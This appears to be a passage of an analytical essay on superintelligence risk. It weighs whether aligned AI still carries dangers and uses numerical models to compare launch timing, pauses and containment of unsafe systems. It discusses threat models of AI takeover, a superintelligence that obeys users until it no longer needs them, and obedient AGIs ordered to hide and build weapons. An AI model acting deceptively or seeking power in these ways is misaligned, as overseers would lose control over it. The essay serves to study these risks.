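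Giving AI systems too many rights or too much freedom could also be a mistake. If people gave every AI instance a vote, most political power would go to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. More freedom might make an AI takeover easier or speed up the gradual disempowerment of humans, though it might also give AI systems less reason to deceive people.

An aligned superintelligence should be able to help with these problems, but finding the right answer doesn't guarantee acting on it. An earlier essay, *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025), points out that moral philosophers nearly all agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. A superintelligence that did what people want might likewise know that a practice was wrong and carry on with it. To avoid this, it would have to do what is right even when people want something else, so its values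 would need to be correct.

Dickens also doubts that AI will find the right answers in time. Developers train AI by scoring its output, and nobody knows how to score philosophy at the highest level. He writes that experts can tell Kant is better than an undergraduate, but he questions whether they can tell if Kant is better than Hume. He therefore expects AI to become good at AI research before philosophy, and superintelligence to arrive before anyone has solved the necessary problems.

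calebp, who commented on the essay, found this unconvincing. If humans can make progress on these problems, human-level AI presumably can as well, and a superintelligence would almost by definition be better at philosophy than current humans. calebp's view seems right as far as ability goes, at least by human standards. It doesn't answer the point about factory farming, which is about motivation. It may not answer the point about timing either, since good philosophy that arrives after someone has locked in the wrong values is too late.

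Asking a superintelligence which values to adopt also poses a subtler problem. According to a commenter on Dickens's later essay, the alignment writer Vladimir Nesov holds that even showing someone a list of options could make their choice illegitimate, unless they could have come up with the same list without exposure to a superintelligence. Otherwise the values might really be the adviser's. By this very high standard, much ordinary education would look suspicious. But a milder version of the worry is reasonable, because nobody knows how to tell whether such a persuasive adviser has informed people or steered them.

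Dickens concedes that an aligned superintelligence might handle the welfare of AI systems and wild animals better than humans would if they had more time, since most people don't care much about it. If he is right, leaving the decisions to people doesn't reliably prevent moral catastrophe either.

### What people can leave to the superintelligence

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the argument that people should work on alignment now and leave other problems for later. The reasoning is that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so the other problems won't matter, while an aligned one can solve them.

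Forethought agrees that some problems can wait for a superintelligence. For example, searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon find them much faster. To identify such problems, Forethought asks whether a problem arises before a superintelligence can help, and whether some way of solving it disappears before then.

| Problem | Can it wait for an aligned superintelligence? | Reason |
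|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Yes | AI would soon overtake the early work |
| Nanotechnology, technology that reshapes preferences | Mostly | Both probably come late, though a few experts should start now |
| Seizure of power by a small group | No | It can happen first, and the winners would control the superintelligence |
| Agreements between rivals to share power | No | The winner of a race has no reason left to sign |
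| Settlement of other star systems | Only if countries agree to hold off | First arrivals could keep what they claim indefinitely |
| Laws on digital minds | Not entirely | Early rules may last |

Agreements to share power show most clearly why an opportunity can disappear. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning the race to superintelligence, and the winner gets everything. A guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources is the same amount on average, but almost anyone would prefer the guarantee, since the first fifth of that wealth matters far more than the last. Every country may therefore have a reason to agree to share before the race is over, whereas afterwards the winner would be giving up most of its power and getting nothing in return.

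The winner might not keep such a promise. AI that enforces treaties might solve this, but countries would need to have it and trust it before the race ended. An unbreakable agreement would also be a form of lock-in itself, so its terms would have to be good.

The other difficulty is that leaders may have too little time to make decisions. Forethought thinks that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched human research effort, which grows about 4% a year. It expects this to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a much riskier course. Superintelligent advisers might help a lot, but human leaders would still have to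 understand the advice, and elections, treaties and institutions run on slow schedules.

Forethought's case is weakest where it assumes that people will keep making the decisions. A superintelligence with authority to act would not have to wait for a cabinet to understand its advice. But handing over that authority may itself be irreversible, so saving time this way makes it more important to get the system's values right beforehand.

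### How far the dangers raise A

A, the expected loss if the superintelligence is aligned, depends partly on whether these dangers are independent of each other. Dickens lists eight kinds of problem and says that the future could be catastrophic if even one remains unsolved. Suppose each has a 90% chance of being solved. If they are independent, the chance of solving all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, which leaves a 57% chance that at least one remains. If they all depend on who wins the contest over values, as the second commenter thinks, then either all eight are solved or none are, and the chance of failure is only 10%. The dangers are probably partly linked. A group that seizes power also gets to decide how to treat digital minds, but a healthy democracy could still treat them horribly.

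An unsolved problem isn't automatically as bad as extinction, either. Here is one made-up set of numbers for a world with an aligned superintelligence, with 1 again standing for the loss of everything:

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Contribution to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People share power and correct their mistakes | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting tyranny or moral error, but people survive | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
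| Extinction, for example in a war with new weapons | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Something worse than extinction | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.30 |

With M = 1 and p = 0.2, the danger before the outcome is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.44. If the system turns out aligned, the danger falls by almost a third to 0.30, which is still huge.

The second row is the most debatable, because the loss depends on what one measures. Dickens counts a problem as existential if it permanently destroys most of the potential flourishing of the future. By that measure, a comfortable but stagnant dictatorship could be nearly as bad as extinction. Putting its loss at 0.9 raises A to 0.42. Someone who mainly cares about whether people now alive survive and live decently might put the loss at 0.1, which lowers A to 0.18. Some people argue that a slow and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial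 point of view, and they would put the loss lower still.

Only outcomes worse than extinction could push A above M. The loss in the fourth row of the table would have to be 16 instead of 2 for A to reach 1. Someone who thinks astronomical numbers of digital minds might suffer could accept a loss that large, but a misaligned superintelligence might cause such suffering too, which would also raise M.

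None of these writers argues that A equals M. Kulveit and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction or something similar, which would be a loss about as large as M, but they don't say that this scenario is certain. Forethought explicitly denies that its list of dangers means an intelligence explosion will be a disaster. Dickens comes closest to equating A and M. If power-hungry people have a 95% chance of winning, and their victory would destroy 90% of the future's value, A is at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and alignment would lower the danger by less than 0.03. This result depends on both his pessimism about who wins and his demanding measure of loss, and he applies the pessimism only to a world where power is already extremely unequal.

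A also accounts for a larger share of the total danger as misalignment becomes less likely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. His figures cover extinction from AI in general, so they only roughly approximate p. If p falls from 0.45 to 0.065 while A stays at 0.30 and M at 1, the total danger drops from about 0.62 to 0.35, but the share from an aligned superintelligence rises from 27% to 81%. People who have become optimistic about alignment therefore have more reason than others to work on power concentration, disempowerment and moral error.

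## How one safe superintelligence could lead to unsafe ones

Suppose a company builds an aligned superintelligence and its owners behave well. Everyone else now knows that superintelligence is possible, and many of the company's employees know how to build one. If that knowledge helps someone build another superintelligence without the safeguards, the first one could lead to the disaster its builders worked to avoid.

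### A shared technical path

Connor Leahy, the US director of the campaign group ControlAI, expects a safe superintelligence to lead to unsafe ones because he thinks an uncontrolled system is easier to build than a safe one and lies on the same technical path. He writes in *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* that he knows of nobody working on a safe superintelligence who can explain how to prevent this. He thinks a project could avoid the problem by keeping its work absolutely secret, finding a technical path so different that its discoveries wouldn't help anyone build an uncontrolled system, or waiting for a global ban.

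Secrecy makes the project itself more dangerous. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* warns that only a tiny group would read the reports on a secret project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. Corporate leaders and a few people from the executive branch of the US government would decide which safety concerns to take seriously, and nobody outside that group could catch their mistakes.

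It's hard to see what a separate technical path would look like, since whatever made a controllable system superhuman would presumably still work without the controls. The remaining option is the ban, and Leahy refers to proposals such as MAGIC, in which a single international institution would do the advanced research and governments would forbid it everywhere else. People could still use the AI applications that are safe today under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

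Leahy's argument relies on unsafe superintelligence being "vastly easier" to build than safe superintelligence. A controllable superintelligence is at least as hard to build as a superintelligence of any kind, because it is one. But that doesn't show that it is vastly harder, and Leahy asserts this more than he argues for it. Nobody knows whether superintelligent systems would develop good values by default. If they did, his claim would be false, because people would have to make an extra effort to build dangerous ones.

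A commenter on Leahy's post thinks people could narrow the gap in difficulty. If a textbook gave simple enough instructions for building safe superintelligence, people would tend to build the safe kind, and a pause would give them time to write the textbook. Some researchers hope that AI systems will write it, but the systems would have to finish before anyone could build an unsafe superintelligence. The commenter would feel much better about this plan if people first spent 30 years aligning systems at the level of Mythos, a 2026 model from Anthropic.

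This would give a pause a clear purpose, but nobody can measure the gap, so it would be hard to know when to end the pause. The textbook would also help only people who wanted to build a safe system.

### The power that superintelligence confers

Nielsen doubts that everyone will want a safe superintelligence. Militaries are unlikely to accept a system that refuses to look for certain truths, as are many open-source groups and idealists who value knowledge for its own sake. Removing safeguards can also be cheap. He cites a team led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent.

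Nielsen thinks unrestricted systems will always have an advantage over restricted ones. Understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal, and anyone can check progress against reality. Safeguards depend on what people consider acceptable, which is complicated, changes over time and differs between groups. He therefore calls alignment unstable, even if it works for a while in a particular system.

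He is most worried that superintelligence will discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a broader version of this idea, in which the technology could also be expensive and difficult. People might take centuries to find such a recipe, or never find it, but a superintelligence could find it quickly. He therefore thinks controlling the system would not be enough to keep people safe.

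In a later essay, *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares aligned AI to "safe" matches. Societies prevent fires by changing everything around the matches, with fire codes, better building materials and alarms, rather than by changing the matches themselves. He thinks the same is true of superintelligence, and that a civilisation has to keep solving the alignment problem "over and over again" as new threats appear.

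This argument depends on whether recipes for ruin exist, and Nielsen acknowledges that nobody has found one. He thinks they likely exist, but an acquaintance he respects enormously thinks this is extremely unlikely, and neither can prove their view. He also grants that if people in 5000 BCE had imagined individuals with a thousand times as much destructive power, they would have expected widespread destruction, which better institutions prevented. He worries that institutions won't improve fast enough this time.

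### Safety aids and a later fall

Nielsen also thinks alignment research brings this danger closer. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, began developing it in the mid-2010s as a way to align AI. RLHF later made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history, which helped start a race to build superintelligence. Nielsen believes many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similar more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

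The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, take a similar worry to its logical extreme. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for some chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

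1. AI will suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

This reasoning implies that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is highly implausible. The reasoning doesn't apply to most safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

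Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that each further improvement is harder to make, whereas doing damage takes no precision. AI could help with safety too. But even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and the result would be worse the more powerful AI had become.

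Others would reduce the damage from a failure, like someone who puts a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs, but they think a catastrophe is much harder to undo than to cause. They also concede that some measures, like handles fixed to the rock, would both prevent a fall and soften it, and that these could be a great idea.

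The holist replies that we should consider everything that happens, not just the first failure. In one of the paper's own examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack bigger, but you should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the future of AI isn't fixed like the terrorist's plan, since an early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one, but they agree the matter is complicated.

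The holist's reply seems to me the best of the three. A climber who falls from four feet can get up and start again, and AI developers can do the same after an early failure. Withholding safety measures helps only if the early failure makes people stop or at least proceed more carefully. Otherwise, they would still reach dangerously advanced AI, with extra disasters on the way.

The argument holds even if the later disaster is uncertain. Suppose that without safety measures, an early failure is certain to cause a loss of 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the loss of everything, but makes people stop for good. With safety measures, people continue and face some probability of losing everything. The measures do more harm than good if that probability is above 0.1. To justify them, an optimist would have to be more than 90% confident of avoiding the later disaster.

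### Whether useful systems have to be controllable

Some critics argue that developers can't treat control as optional, because a system that ignores its instructions is of little use to the people who built it. On this view, anyone who builds a superintelligence to achieve something has to solve much of the safety problem first. ChatGPT supports both this reply and Nielsen's argument. The critics point out that GPT-3.5, the model behind it, wasn't vastly more intelligent than its predecessor GPT-3, but training on human feedback made it vastly more useful.

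The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), thinks there is some truth in this. He regards safety as one of AI's capabilities and expects it to become critical as AI does more on its own. But he doubts that companies will make AI safe in time without a deliberate effort. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in every 16 million flights, but fatalities per kilometre took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold. He thinks AI could make the equivalent of the leap from bicycles to spaceships in a decade.

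Companies also have much stronger reasons to fix some problems than others. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, quickly learned racial slurs from Twitter users. As Nielsen points out, embarrassments like this gave later developers a good reason to prevent such behavior in their models. The market corrects problems much less well when the harm falls on other people or takes years to appear, as with asbestos. A superintelligence that obeyed its users until it no longer needed them would pass every commercial test up to that point.

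Nielsen is right that safety research speeds up the arrival of superintelligence if safety and capability advance together. They probably don't always, so how much alignment work speeds it up depends on the kind of work. For example, a tool that located a model's knowledge of bomb-making would help developers remove that knowledge, but it wouldn't help them teach the model calculus.

The reply is most convincing when the worry is that someone will build an unsafe system by accident. It doesn't address the danger from people who want a controllable superintelligence for a terrible purpose.

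### Obedient systems under rival owners

Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), argues that people could use AGIs to bring disaster even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, partly because such systems are probably easier to build than ones with good values of their own, and partly because the people in charge like power. If nobody stops the technology from spreading, more and more people will control AGIs that can make themselves smarter.

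One of them could then tell an AGI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, and use them to improve its intelligence and weapons until it could win. The factories could be underground or far from Earth. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This one would be played only once, because the loser wouldn't get another turn. He expects the worst people to strike first, since decent people are more reluctant to risk mass destruction.

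The owners' values make a big difference. Suppose there are two owners, and a ruthless one values peace at 60, victory by surprise attack at 100, a war in which both attack at 10, and defeat without a fight at 0. Attacking is then better whatever the other owner does. A decent owner might value a victory by surprise attack at only 40, because of the bloodshed. That owner prefers peace, but if q is the probability that the other will attack, attacking is still better when

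40(1 − q) + 10q > 60(1 − q),

which means when q is above two-thirds. Fear can therefore make decent people attack too. If the values stay the same with more owners, and each of the others independently has a 10% chance of attacking, a decent owner will hold back when there are ten others but not when there are eleven.

This roughly fits Herd's view that humanity could survive for a while if a handful of governments controlled such systems. Nuclear deterrence has held so far, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons. He doubts that even a handful of governments could keep the peace indefinitely, unless the AIs found ways to cooperate that no human has thought of.

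A commenter replied that Herd's premises conflict. Herd assumes that AGI spreads because the first group to have one will find it hard to stop everyone else from building one. But if whoever attacks first wins, the first group could have won by attacking before it had any rivals. And if even a winning attacker can't prevent new rivals, the victory won't last. Herd answered that stopping everyone else could be possible but dangerous and bloody, so decent people would put it off until someone worse did it.

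That answer is reasonable, but it makes the spread of AGI less certain. After two days of discussion, Herd himself concluded that the first groups would probably try to stop the others, even at considerable risk. He hopes they will declare a global moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits widely. If they keep the power for themselves instead, the danger is that the owners of a single system seize power.

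### Whether safe systems could contain unsafe ones

Barak thinks humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, as long as aligned ones are much more powerful. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. Sent 200 years into the past, it might have ruled the world, but today other countries are strong enough to contain it. The damage a hostile system can do likewise depends on its power relative to everyone else's. As a first approximation, he measures that power by how much computing each side has.

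Suppose unsafe systems run on a share u of the world's computing power, and the owners of the rest devote a share d of theirs to defence. If it takes k units of defensive computing to counter one unit of attack, the defenders hold as long as

d(1 − u) ≥ ku.

If unsafe systems have 1% of the computing power and everyone else uses 10% of theirs for defence, the defenders can hold them off as long as k is at most 9.9. If k is 100, they can do so only if unsafe systems have less than about 0.1% of the computing power.

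Barak accepts that k might not be 1, but he doesn't think it can be enormous, because very large attacks are disproportionately difficult. Killing a thousand people at once, for example, is much harder than killing them in many small attacks. He also thinks extra intelligence would often have helped defenders more than attackers, as at Pearl Harbor. And he expects aligned systems to discover dangerous technologies before unaligned ones do, which would allow time to prepare.

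Nielsen's example of fire, by contrast, suggests that defence can cost far more than attack. Anyone can start a fire for free, but according to an estimate he cites, the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. A recipe for ruin would be much worse, because if a small, fixed amount of computing power is enough to end humanity, having a large share of the total doesn't protect the defenders unless they can also find and stop every attacker. Discovering the recipe first doesn't help if no defence can be prepared. One reader of Barak's essay suggested that the number of people one evil person can kill has risen with technology throughout history, which is a reason to expect k to rise too.

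Barak and Nielsen disagree mainly about whether recipes for ruin exist. If none exist, holding most of the world's computing power is probably a good defence. But if some do, containment requires very close surveillance of everyone with enough computing power to find one, and even one failure could be fatal.

Another objection is that unsafe superintelligence may come first if it is easier to build, and may run on its developer's own computers with plenty of power from the start. A safe system could overtake it only if the unsafe one was slow to take control and failed to sabotage its rival, and if people could build something both safe and stronger under that pressure. Barak agrees that a world with only one superintelligence would be doomed if that system wanted to destroy humanity. This objection matters less if the first superintelligence turns out safe, because the defenders then have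 a head start.

### When the argument goes through

A safe superintelligence leads to catastrophe in this way only if other people learn how to build one, somebody builds an unsafe one or orders an obedient one to attack, and the safe systems fail to stop it. Building the safe system must also make catastrophe more likely than halting would have, which depends on what everyone else would do if its developer halted.

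Here is a made-up example in which the developer's own system is certain to be aligned:

| Decision | Chance that a hostile or misused superintelligence appears | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer halts alone and rivals continue | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| The developer builds an aligned superintelligence | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Everyone halts | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

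Building the system makes a hostile or misused one more likely, as Leahy and Nielsen fear, but also provides a defence against it. The developer should therefore build the system rather than halt alone, although it would be much better if everyone halted. Adding a 20% chance that the developer's system is misaligned and destroys everything raises the middle figure to about 0.42, which doesn't change the order.

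With the original numbers, halting alone is better than building if the aligned system would fail to stop the hostile one more than 89% of the time, which is likely only if attack is far easier than defence. The worldwide halt is no longer better than building if the chance that someone breaks it and builds a hostile superintelligence exceeds 27%. So whether the spread of unsafe systems is a good reason to halt depends heavily on how many developers would halt and how well anyone could enforce a halt.

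## The case that success ends the danger and that waiting costs lives

Even during a worldwide halt that everyone obeyed, people would keep dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure, and humanity would stay exposed to other threats that it might remove. Some people who take the risks of AI seriously therefore think that a safe superintelligence would end most of the danger humanity faces, and that waiting for it causes deaths every day.

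### The last draw from the urn

One way to picture extinction risk is as an urn of balls, a few of which kill everyone. Each great technological gamble draws a ball, and a civilisation that keeps drawing will eventually pick a deadly one. A company that goes ahead with a project it believes has a 10% chance of causing extinction seems to be taking one more draw on everyone's behalf.

The alignment writer Vladimir Nesov thinks building superintelligence differs from other gambles. If the project succeeds, he expects a stable situation with robust safety and "no future draws". A 10% risk could be worth taking once if success would end all the later risks, even though taking such risks repeatedly would be suicidal.

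Nesov doesn't conclude that the companies are right to go ahead, because that depends on the alternative. If one company stopped, another would probably build superintelligence, but humanity as a whole could coordinate a pause, and Nesov thinks it could survive a long one. Wars and pandemics might set civilisation back by millennia, but he considers the risk that anything except AI will kill literally everyone to be vanishingly small for now. The next technology that might do so is a kind of advanced biotechnology, which he expects to be many decades away. He therefore favours a global pause of at least that length, provided people use the time to work hard on alignment.

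### One-off risk and yearly risk

The disagreement is about how a risk that people run once compares with a risk they run every year. Bostrom uses the terms "transition" risk for the danger of launching superintelligence and "state" risk for danger that builds up for as long as people stay in the same situation. Even a small state risk becomes large if it lasts long enough. If humanity without superintelligence has a 0.2% chance of going extinct each year, the chance of extinction within a century is

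1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

A single 10% gamble that removed all later risk would be safer than that. Five separate 10% gambles would be much worse, with about a 41% chance that at least one goes wrong (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41).

| Path over the next century | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| No superintelligence, 0.2% risk every year | 18% |
| One 10% gamble now, no risk afterwards | 10% |
| One 10% gamble now, then 0.1% risk every year | 19% |
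| Five 10% gambles, no other risk | 41% |
| Wait 16 years at 0.2% a year, then one 1.9% gamble, no risk afterwards | 5% |

With these made-up numbers, the gamble comes out ahead within a century only if success cuts the yearly risk by more than half. So the argument works only if the first superintelligence can stop people from building unsafe ones or defeat the ones they build. Otherwise, each new superintelligence is another gamble, even after the first succeeds. But whoever controls a superintelligence with that power can overrule everyone else on a technology this important, so ending the gambles may require the kind of lock-in that makes an aligned superintelligence dangerous in other ways.

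The argument also holds only if the yearly risk is fairly high. If it is 0.02% instead of 0.2%, a century without superintelligence carries only a 2% chance of extinction, and a 10% gamble looks much worse than waiting.

The last row of the table most weakens the case for launching soon. It assumes that each year of safety work cuts the risk of a launch by a tenth of its current value, so a 10% risk becomes 9%, then 8.1%. In a simple 2021 model by D. Binder, which Bostrom cites, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by no more, proportionally, than the background risk, or state risk, would lower the chance of surviving until launch. In this example that happens after about 16 years. Waiting that long adds about 3% of state risk, but the total risk is still half that of an immediate launch.

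So even if building superintelligence safely would end the danger, that isn't a reason to try now. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they made its survival more likely.

### Surgery instead of roulette

His 2026 paper arrives at much shorter delays because it is based instead on what would be best for people who are already alive. The yearly risk that matters most to them is their own death.

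About 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient with advanced heart disease. Unlike someone who declines to play Russian roulette, this patient is still in danger after refusing, with only several more months to expect and a small but growing chance of a fatal attack each day. The operation might kill the patient immediately or give them many healthy years. A sensible patient would ask how risky it is, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available.

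The simplest model in the paper offers only two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. That corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

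(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%.

The 97% figure is easy to misuse. One commenter noticed that a footnote lets x stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the share of people who die. Under the model, it would therefore be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer this horrible deal to a 97% chance of extinction, since the survivors could rebuild.

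Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and that he never meant to call such a risk acceptable. He also thinks killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the outcomes are the same. The commenter accepted the first point but noted that in the more elaborate models, the best time to launch can still come when the risk is very high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, for example, the best time is when it has dropped to 32%.

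### How long the patient should wait

The more elaborate models ask when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, and k the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Expected lifespan is then highest if people launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

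(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

Bostrom sets a person's annual risk of death at 1 in 40 before superintelligence and 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch. If safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year, launching becomes the better choice in his model once that risk falls to 18.6%. A project that starts with a 20% risk reaches this threshold in eight months, and one that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years. A project that starts at 5% is already below the threshold, so under the model, it should launch immediately.

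The model's delays are longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves very fast, the risk is soon small enough to launch. If it hardly improves, waiting achieves little, and launching at once is best in the model unless the risk is close to 100%.

The basic model values a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people would disagree, so the paper adds a discount of 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 and 40 years about 18, and the break-even risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 44%. The next version assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. The last version adds diminishing returns, because few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. The table shows the best delay for each version if safety work cuts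 the risk by 10% a year.

| Version of the model | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life also twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With diminishing returns as well | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

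These delays differ fairly little between versions, but they differ much more if safety improves by only 1% a year. At that rate, with a 50% risk now, the recommended delays in the four versions are zero, 29 years, zero and 4.4 years.

All of the models make a simplification that makes waiting look deadlier than it is. They give everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. But most deaths occur among the old, and 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Over the first few years, the models therefore include more than three times as many deaths as there would be.

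Using 0.76% instead of 2.5% lowers the threshold in the basic model from 18.6% to about 6%, and a project that starts with a 20% risk should wait about 11 years instead of eight months. (The wait is slightly shorter if the model accounts for people now alive dying at a higher rate as they age.) A year of delay means about 62 million deaths, but one percentage point of extinction risk means 82 million expected deaths, even if only people alive today count. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile if it would cut the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

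In the model, the wait eventually ends, because the risk falls over time until it reaches the threshold for launching. A commenter mistakenly suggested that if waiting three years is best today, waiting three more will be best next year. But Bostrom concedes that real decision-makers could keep delaying. If they are never very old or very sick, each new group might have its own reasons to put off the launch.

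### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, people could launch a superintelligence today, and safety improves at a constant rate. The later models divide the future into the time before the capability exists and the time after, when people could launch but may choose not to. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the capability arrives, because researchers could then test and adjust the real system instead of its weaker predecessors, and use its abilities to help them. Later they would run out of easy improvements.

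In one of his eight scenarios, the capability is five years away. If the risk of a launch is 50% today, that risk would fall as follows.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the capability exists | 5 years | 5% | 39% |
| First work on the real system | 0.3 years | 70% | 27% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 20% |
| Ordinary progress | 5 years | 5% | 16% |
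| Slow basic research | No limit | 2% | Still falling |

The best policy here is to pause for 1.3 years after the capability arrives and launch at the end of the third stage. That pause cuts the risk almost in half, while waiting another five years would lower it by only four or five more percentage points.

The paper also considers what people should do if they could make the capability arrive sooner. In this scenario, they should skip the first five years and still pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years before the capability would otherwise have existed. They would accept a risk of about 26% instead of 20% to get the benefits five years earlier. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

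Correcting the death rate would probably weaken the first half of the slogan, because it lowers the estimated number of deaths during those five years of waiting. It would probably also lengthen the best pause. When Bostrom reruns this scenario with a death rate that drops to 1 in 1,400 once the capability exists, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. The real death rate lies between the rates in the two runs.

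The second half depends on someone being able to stop when a working superintelligence is ready to use. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its head start to take extra precautions, since this needs no new regulations and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he also says the leaders are only a few months ahead, which is less than the pause his model recommends. A longer pause would require rivals to cooperate. He suggests, for instance, that the United States and China could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

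In another model, people don't know how dangerous the system is, and they start by treating seven risk levels from 1% to 99% as equally likely. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk by 1.5 percentage points, because people no longer wait as long for systems that turn out to be fairly safe.

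The tests are useful only if the people in charge would hold back a system that failed them. Developers who announce a launch date and keep to it regardless of the results would get none of this benefit.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom stresses that his models leave out how a pause would come about. An early pause could look pointless in hindsight and make people less willing to stop when it matters. Development could move to secret programmes or less careful countries. If governments exempted national security, more of the work would go to the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of coups. Hardware and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, and AI could then leap ahead when it ended, leaving people no time to adapt. The bodies enforcing a worldwide ban could acquire totalitarian powers, or a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone deciding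 that it should.

One commenter replied that most of these are cases of a failed pause, and that a real worldwide pause would also cover hardware and algorithms and end only by global consensus. The commenter also doubted that enforcement would need a totalitarian state, because governments already control nuclear material and large data centres are currently no harder to control.

The comparison with nuclear material seems reasonable for now, though it gets weaker if people learn to build dangerous systems on ordinary computers. The rest of the reply partly misses the point, because someone who campaigns for a complete pause may get an incomplete one and has to consider how likely that is. The possible failures don't show that going faster is better, however. They are mostly reasons to care about how a pause works, and some of them, such as secret military projects, could happen without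 any pause.

### People who are not alive yet

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the paper. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation or whether digital minds have moral status, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The result depends largely on leaving out future generations. If nearly all the value at stake lies in the future, individual deaths during the wait matter much less than the chance that humanity dies out. With the same 0.2% yearly extinction risk as before, and safety work that cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, people should then launch when the launch risk has fallen to 1.9%, instead of 18.6%. A project that starts at 20% should wait about 22 years.

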